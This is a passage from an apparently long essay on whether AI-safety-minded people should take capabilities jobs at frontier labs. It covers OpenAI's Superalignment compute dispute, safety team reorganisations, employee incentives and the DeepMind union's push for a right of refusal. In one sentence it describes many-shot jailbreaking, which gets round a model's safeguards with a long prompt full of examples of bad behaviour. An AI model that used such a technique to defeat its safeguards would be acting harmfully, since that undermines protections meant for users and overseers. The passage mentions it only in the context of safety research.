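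Samin answered that if the company had misled employees into joining, it did not matter whether their work happened to be beneficial. He also rejected the hope that Anthropic would use its strongest models for safety research, arguing that a superhuman system would kill people instead of helping them and a weaker one could not solve the problem. His claim about weaker systems is too strong, because AI agents that are not superhuman have already produced useful alignment results, though only on problems with clear scores.

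His evidence about promises is relevant even for people who accept the race argument, because they are counting on Anthropic to behave well when the pressure is greater. A company that drops inconvenient commitments now is less likely to keep its commitments later. Anthropic could still be the best of the labs, but the advantage of helping it win would be smaller.

One commenter noted that the appeal applied to very few readers, since hardly any of them worked at Anthropic or planned to. Nobody is publicly known to have left because of it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned the next September, gave other reasons.

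### A defence from inside Anthropic

Some people who break the norm share most of the beliefs behind it. In an online argument about whether lab staff were evil, an Anthropic employee wrote that they worked on capabilities because they thought it reduced existential risk on balance. They put the chance that this was "a horrible mistake and immensely harmful for the world" at around 25%. They also thought capability work at other labs was probably quite bad for the world.

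This employee thinks most lab workers are either ordinary people with a vague story about doing good or principled people trying hard to improve the world. They do not think their work will cause a catastrophe, so taking the job is not like knowingly doing harm. Many may be careless about the arguments, but most people would be just as careless. The employee wanted critics to focus on specific wrongs, such as broken commitments and cowardly public statements.

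Others replied that good intentions do not remove responsibility. They argued that the law can hold a company liable for a harmful product even if it followed every safety procedure, and that someone who helps to build a dangerous machine should be held responsible in a similar way. One critic compared lab workers unfavourably with tobacco workers, since smoking kills about 8 million people a year and superintelligence could kill all 8 billion. Another said it was no excuse that most people would be equally careless, because most people do not have jobs with such power over everyone else.

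The employee estimates a 25% chance that the work does harm, which is a large risk to accept. If the work otherwise does good, the good must be at least a third as large as the harm for the gamble to break even. That is plausible if both outcomes are small changes in the chance of extinction. The decision also depends on how much good a capability worker can do when things go well, which is harder to estimate than the chance of being wrong.

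Another defender hoped that many safety-minded people would stay on capability teams, though this person would usually advise against joining one. If only the most worried employees feel the pressure to leave, each departure leaves a team that is less worried on average. A former whistleblower at a media company replied that changing a company's culture was close to impossible and that few people would be willing to upend their lives to report what they saw.

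### What social pressure costs and achieves

The clearest benefit of the norm is that people do not have to work out the ethics of each job offer alone while a recruiter and a large salary encourage them to accept. Someone who has told friends that they will not do capability work is less likely to drift into it. Friends can also help a person who leaves a lab find other work, though disapproval alone does not create jobs. Barnes, in *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies*, explains that safety organisations often cannot manage more staff even when their cause needs more people, and that applicants with excellent credentials may lack the specific skills and knowledge a job requires.

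Pressure to conform can also make people think less clearly. Habryka reported that many alignment researchers found it hard to think in Berkeley's social scene and felt they did better work after getting some distance from it. That was a problem with the community in general, but a strict norm against capability work would probably make it worse. A researcher who decided the risks were lower than their friends thought would have a reason to keep quiet, so their friends would hear fewer good objections.

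Alexander's warning about driving away AI researchers has partly come true, though shaming was not the main cause. Critics and labs have fought over laws, resignations and secrecy, but this has evidently not ended cooperation. Lab staff still publish with outside safety researchers, and more than a thousand signed the 2026 letter on pacing AI. Sharp criticism may still discourage individuals, since a capability researcher who expects to be called evil is less likely to attend a safety event or ask for advice about leaving.

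The norm also slows labs most when their staff care about it. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 researchers. Staff at the first read these forums, and social pressure persuades 50 of them to leave, but only five leave the second. Under the earlier assumptions about replacement, the first lab loses about four days over two years and the second about ten hours. The first lab falls behind, but by much less than the four years between Alexander's dates for OpenAI and Facebook. Since resignations alone slow AI so little, the norm probably has more effect if it keeps exceptional people out of the field or makes a whole group willing to act together.

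### Where safety researchers go, and what changed in 2026

There is little public data on where people trained in AI safety end up working. More than 40% of the first group in Anthropic's safety fellowship joined the company full-time, according to Granted AI, a website about grants. That figure does not show how many of them do capability work, and a company's own fellowship is partly a way to recruit. Without similar figures for independent programmes, nobody can tell whether the norm against capability work has changed where most trainees go.

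In 2026 there are signs that the community is becoming less tolerant of capability work, but also doubts about what counts. Four years after the complaint about AI salespeople, one of the main defenders of tolerance said, when asked, that the critic had been "significantly closer to the correct position". But the defender added that neither side had asked the more important question of whether anyone could separate alignment from capability research clearly enough to decide whom to ostracise.

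Funding is changing too. The Future of Life Institute did not take applications for its fellowships in autumn 2026. It said it was reassessing the programme but did not say whether the pledge was a reason. The Long-Term Future Fund is closing. Other funders are working out how to spend billions of dollars in expected donations from AI company employees, according to *Closing the LTFF*. That money could pay for many of the independent jobs people need to be able to turn down capability work. But much of it will come from shares that capability work made valuable, and an organisation that depends on these donations may hesitate to tell its donors to quit.

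## How do labs treat staff who will work only on safety?

Many critics of capability work still accept safety jobs at the companies that do it, but whether those jobs stay focused on safety depends largely on the employer. Labs usually accommodate people who don't want to make models more powerful by hiring them into a separate safety team. Recruits apply to work on alignment, interpretability or security, and in most weeks their manager gives them only tasks in that field.

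### What a safety hire can decline

Anthropic advertises alignment research and pretraining as different jobs, so an applicant can take one without agreeing to the other. The company does employ many people outside capability work. In 2024 about 8% of its staff worked on security alone. Some advertisements separate the two kinds of work less clearly. For example, OpenAI invited alignment researchers in one advertisement to push the frontier of language models as well.

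Being on a safety team protects an employee less than a right to refuse would. Such a right would specify which work the employee may turn down and protect their pay and promotion if they did. Staff at Google DeepMind in London are campaigning for one, so presumably their contracts don't include it. It is unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI has ever put one in writing, because employment terms are mostly private. Applicants who care about this may want to ask before signing.

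Declining capability work can be awkward for staff who have no written right to do so. In *Nick Joseph on whether Anthropic's AI safety policy is up to the task*, Joseph recalls that Ethan Perez's safety team was asked during a staff retreat to help with capability research for Claude 3 Opus, and spent two weeks on it. Some of the team did not take part. Joseph did not say why, so they may have declined or been busy. Anyone who objected would have had to say so during what Joseph called "a major fire", after their manager had agreed to help. Anthropic might have accepted a refusal without complaint, but few people would raise an objection of principle for the first time at that moment.

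Joseph also gave a reason why a lab might see little need for an opt-out. He doesn't think of safety and capabilities as "separate tracks that are racing", because much safety work relies on capability advances. His example was a paper by one of Anthropic's safety teams on many-shot jailbreaking, which gets round a model's safeguards by filling a very long prompt with examples of bad behaviour. The team could study this only because models that accept very long prompts already existed. He is right, but the team could have used models that other people had built, so safety researchers may need capability advances without having to produce them.

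### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI admitted it had no way to steer such a system or stop it from "going rogue", and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites someone familiar with the team's work who said that nobody ever explained how to calculate the promised 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and nearly all of it in the fourth. On that last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing and still said in 2026 that it was keeping its promise.

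The pledge also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total tripled every year after that, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. To keep pace with the rest of a growing lab, a safety team needs a share of the lab's current compute.

About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%, however the figure was interpreted. OpenAI reset its computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between, but the company's leaders routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on getting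 a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work, which left the team without the only member who had enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts suggest that a written pledge did little for the team without a powerful executive to press for it.

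Leike resigned on May 17, 2024, within days of Sutskever's formal departure. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) reports that he ended by telling OpenAI's remaining staff to act with the seriousness their work deserved and saying he was counting on them to change the company's culture. OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company.

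Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said that safety work had to improve to match the stakes of each new model. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about making future models safe. Researchers can reasonably hold that view, but Superalignment's members had joined to work on future systems. By August, Fortune had listed eight more departures, including Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's co-founders.

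For anyone in a safety-only role, the reassignment may be a more useful warning than the missing compute. Kahn does not report what work the 25 people moved to or how much choice they had. An employee whose only protection from capability work is their team loses that protection when the company closes the team, and has to negotiate again with a new manager who has different goals.

### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

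OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff several times since then. It disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. A Mission Alignment team, set up in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam, lasted until early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that its seven employees moved to other teams and that Achiam became the company's "chief futurist". The team's purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, so it hardly replaced Superalignment, a technical research group, though The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes it as Superalignment's successor.

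In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left during a larger restructuring. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Chen argued that safety staff would have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics thought safety teams inside the research organisation would be less independent and less able to block a product.

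In August, the *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Neither side disputed that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk. The spokesperson said that the leaders of this work and of work on AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, moved to studying the implications of recursive self-improvement.

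There is a good argument for spreading the work out. Risk assessors who sit beside the engineers learn about problems sooner, and their warnings are harder for managers to ignore than a central team's. Early in August, OpenAI slowed its next model because the model's cyber abilities had reached the company's own critical threshold, so the checks could still hold a model back. But nobody has said who made that decision, and staff and regulators could more easily have held a single named team responsible.

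The reorganisations also affect people who have resolved to do only safety work. A researcher whose team becomes part of the research organisation may do the same work as before, or may find that their next project is half safety and half product improvement, though no one asked them to change jobs. They could notice the change and object more easily if their offer letter described the work they had agreed to do instead of naming a team.

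### Pressure without an order

Managers rarely need to order a safety researcher onto capability work, because budget decisions can have a similar effect. This may have happened at OpenAI. A researcher who cannot get chips for a long-term alignment project may propose one that also improves the product, because that request is more likely to succeed. They may sincerely believe the new project is the best use of their time.

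Release deadlines affect people who test models and build safeguards. In 2024, Anthropic's responsible scaling policy required stronger protections before the release of any model that reached the company's third AI safety level, ASL-3. Joseph said this put the safety teams "under the same pressure as our product teams", since Anthropic could not earn money from the model until the safeguards were finished. About once a week, someone on a safety team asked him when ASL-3 would arrive. The safety teams had no fixed date to plan around, because their deadline was whenever the training teams produced a sufficiently capable model.

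Joseph considered this one of the policy's strengths. Anthropic would judge its safety teams on whether the safeguards worked, and would have a commercial reason to pay for them. But the people who decide whether a model is dangerous then also hold up its launch. Joseph's main reservation about the policy was that testers might fail to bring out a dangerous ability the model had. "No negative result is final," he said, meaning that a better researcher might succeed where the first one failed. A tired team with a product waiting has a reason to stop looking too early. The later version of the policy, which moved away from hard commitments, may have reduced both this pressure and the company's incentive to fund the safeguards.

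The effect on promotion is harder to observe. A manager can measure a training method that saves 10% of the compute, but cannot easily credit someone with preventing an accident. A safety researcher who wants to advance may therefore move towards work with visible results, such as making a chatbot refuse fewer harmless requests. Reporting lines can add to this pressure. OpenAI's safety teams now report to an executive who also has research responsibilities, so a researcher who argues for delaying a model may be arguing against their own boss's other projects.

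Pay in shares affects safety staff too, since a finding that delays a profitable launch costs them money. Some people who described Superalignment's troubles to Kahn stayed anonymous because they feared losing equity under exit terms that OpenAI soon dropped. Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested shares to leave Anthropic, but few employees would find that easy. Joe Carlsmith notes that investing in AI companies can also bias people outside the labs, though less directly, and that he already owned such stocks. Refusing an employer's equity would therefore not make everyone impartial, but someone who owns shares in several AI companies has less reason to protect any one of them from criticism.

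Several weak pressures can together produce value drift. A researcher might accept a mixed project to get compute, help with a launch because the team is short of people, and later cite both in applying for a promotion. Written limits on the job would not remove the temptation, but the researcher would have to notice each time they crossed one.

### Carlsmith's publishing terms

Carlsmith worried that working at a lab would stop him from telling the public what he thought, so he agreed on rules for his public writing with Anthropic before he started. He needs the company's approval to write publicly about his specific work there, such as his work on the document describing how Claude should behave. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself and without the approval of Anthropic's communications staff. He also informally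 tells those staff what he plans to write about AI.

These terms are generous compared with DeepMind's. Its researchers' contracts ban them for life from disparaging the company, though Google has promised to ease the ban for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Carlsmith used his freedom when he announced his move, writing that he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic, and that he might have pushed harder for regulation than the company had. He had shown the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it.

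The restriction still applies to the subject he will have the most inside knowledge of. If he came to think that Claude's guidelines were dangerous, he would need the company's approval to explain why in public. He also expected less formal limits, such as social pressure, confidential information, a heavy workload and readers who would treat his views differently because of his employer. He said he would see it as a strong reason to leave if he could not do roughly as much public writing as he wanted.

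Carlsmith's agreement covers what he may say, not which work he may decline, but someone could ask for an opt-out from capability work in the same way. They could settle the details before joining, when the lab most wants to hire them. Carlsmith had unusual bargaining power because he was an established writer whom Anthropic wanted for a particular task. An ordinary applicant may have much less, and according to Axios, Anthropic doesn't negotiate its offers. But a lab gives up less by confirming that a safety job will remain a safety job than by raising the salary, at least until it wants that person on something else.

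### Anthropic's interview question

Anthropic tests applicants' attitude to safety before it hires them. Every candidate has a culture interview with an employee chosen for the purpose. One applicant, who spoke to Axios for *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question*, had to say how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero as a result. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral dilemma and how they handled it.

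Applicants remember the stock question differently, some as being about a crash and others as a more general question about safety decisions that would reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a fixed script, which may explain the difference. Two former employees said the question had not always been part of the interview, and posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, suggest applicants were being asked it in 2025. One poster wrote that they had answered honestly that they would not be happy, and that "the interviewer didn't seem to like that answer."

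The question probably puts off some people who care only about money, and the rest learn from it that Anthropic might one day choose a course that ruins them financially. According to a source familiar with the matter, Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. But candidates can easily prepare a good answer. Some candidates at AI companies spend thousands of dollars on interview coaching because a successful interview can raise their pay by far more. With that much to gain from a good answer, what they say in an interview is weak evidence of how they would react to losing a fortune.

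The interview question tests whether applicants would accept the company's decision to stop, but a person who refuses capability work wants the company to accept theirs. A candidate who would be happy for Anthropic to halt everything might still alarm an interviewer by saying they would not help with next month's training run. Applicants could reasonably ask what evidence would lead Anthropic to stop, and what would happen to an employee who reached the same conclusion first.

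### The union drive at Google DeepMind

The most organised attempt by staff at a frontier lab to win the right to refuse work began in London, over military contracts. In late April 2026 Google signed the Pentagon deal that Alex Turner resigned over, which allowed its Gemini models to be used on classified military networks. More than 600 Google employees had signed a letter opposing the deal. Many were already angry that in 2025 Google had dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. DeepMind staff also objected to the Israeli military's use of Google's technology in Gaza.

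In early May, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition, which would let the union bargain on behalf of the London staff. Only union members took part, and there had not yet been a vote of all staff, according to Nolan (2026), *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. A DeepMind employee wrote on ZNetwork that the company's AI workers wanted to cure cancer, not kill for the American and Israeli militaries. They also wanted assurances about redundancies caused by automation.

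The organisers asked Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the old promise and set up an independent ethics body. They also wanted each employee to have the right to refuse on moral grounds to contribute to projects. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) calls this "the right of moral refusal".

Some staff were also considering "research strikes". Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* explains that strikers would abstain from work they expected to significantly improve core products, such as the Gemini assistant. They could keep coming to work and do other research. This would pressure Google's leaders where they would notice it most, without shutting the laboratory.

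In a letter on May 19, Google's leadership declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered to meet them through ACAS, Britain's public mediation service, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The CWU welcomed the talks and expected them to lead to a formal ballot.

That vote had not taken place by the start of December. In Steinhorn (2026), *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, organisers said they expected it soon. It would cover about 1,200 people in London, and they hoped more than half would vote. They were still asking for the right to refuse. According to the organisers, Google's legal position is that a union could negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts or technologies its members work on.

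Under Britain's statutory procedure, a recognised union can make an employer bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but bargaining over anything else requires the employer's agreement. The organisers could therefore win the ballot and still have no legal way to make Google discuss a right to refuse. They would have to persuade the company that agreeing was better than refusing.

DeepMind staff may have leverage over the company. According to the organisers, DeepMind has scarce staff, worries about losing them and has had no layoffs for years. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition and several resigned over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI in drone operations, and Google gave up the contract. But current and former staff told Nolan that their leverage had declined since then because of layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry. Sofia Liguori, a researcher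 who took part in the union drive and then resigned over military contracts, told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" but that staff were not close to one.

### A right to refuse capability work

The DeepMind demand grew out of opposition to particular military and government customers, but its wording could also apply to catastrophic risk. An engineer who believes the next training run could help cause human extinction plainly has a moral ground for declining to work on it. If Google ever agreed to the right as the organisers have described it, managers would have to decide whether it covered that engineer.

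The two kinds of objection are also hard to separate in practice. Google supplies the Pentagon with Gemini, the same family of models it sells to everyone else, so an employee who declines to build a special military version may still help the military by improving the ordinary one. A DeepMind employee quoted by Computer Weekly argued that even administrative uses made killing "cheaper, faster and more efficient". Anyone who accepts that argument has a reason to stop improving Gemini altogether, as research strikers would. Their reason would differ from the strikers', but the effect on the pace of AI would be the same.

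A right to refuse capability work would be harder for a lab to grant than a right to refuse a single contract. Someone who refuses one contract can usually move to another project on the same team. A pretraining engineer who refuses pretraining has refused their whole job, so the right would be useless without a chance to transfer, and the lab may not have a suitable safety post. Colleagues might resent doing the work the person turned down. Managers would also have to decide whether mixed projects count as capability work, and even safety researchers disagree about cases such as commercial work on human feedback.

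A narrower promise would avoid much of the trouble. A safety researcher's offer letter could list a few tasks that the lab will not assign without consent, such as scaling up pretraining runs, making training more efficient, or building practice environments that teach models to do AI research. The letter could also say that the list still applies after a reorganisation and that refusing these tasks will not count against the researcher in a pay review. A lab that already intends to keep its safety staff on safety work would give up little by signing. If it hesitated, the applicant would have reason to suspect that it might assign them other work.

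Even a broad right would probably not slow a lab much. Suppose DeepMind's London office were the whole company and 60 of its 1,200 staff used the right to move from capability work to safety. On the same assumptions as the earlier resignation example, the lab would lose a little over four days in two years, or about two weeks if nobody replaced them. The larger benefit might be 60 more people working on safety, as long as the lab gave them the compute.

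The right could also change whom labs hire. If every employee could refuse capability work at any time, labs would have a reason to avoid applicants who seemed likely to refuse, and could screen for them in culture interviews. Worried people would then be less likely to be hired, though better protected if they were. A right limited to safety staff would carry less of this risk, since labs already expect them to work on safety.

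One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American AI workers worry more about existential risk than about military contracts, and that this might be enough to start their own union movement. The employee said some Anthropic staff are interested in organising, partly because of concerns about how the company is governed. They would face much the same legal obstacle as AI workers in London, because American companies do not have to bargain over business strategy either. A lab in either country could still voluntarily give one employee, or all of them, the right to refuse capability work.
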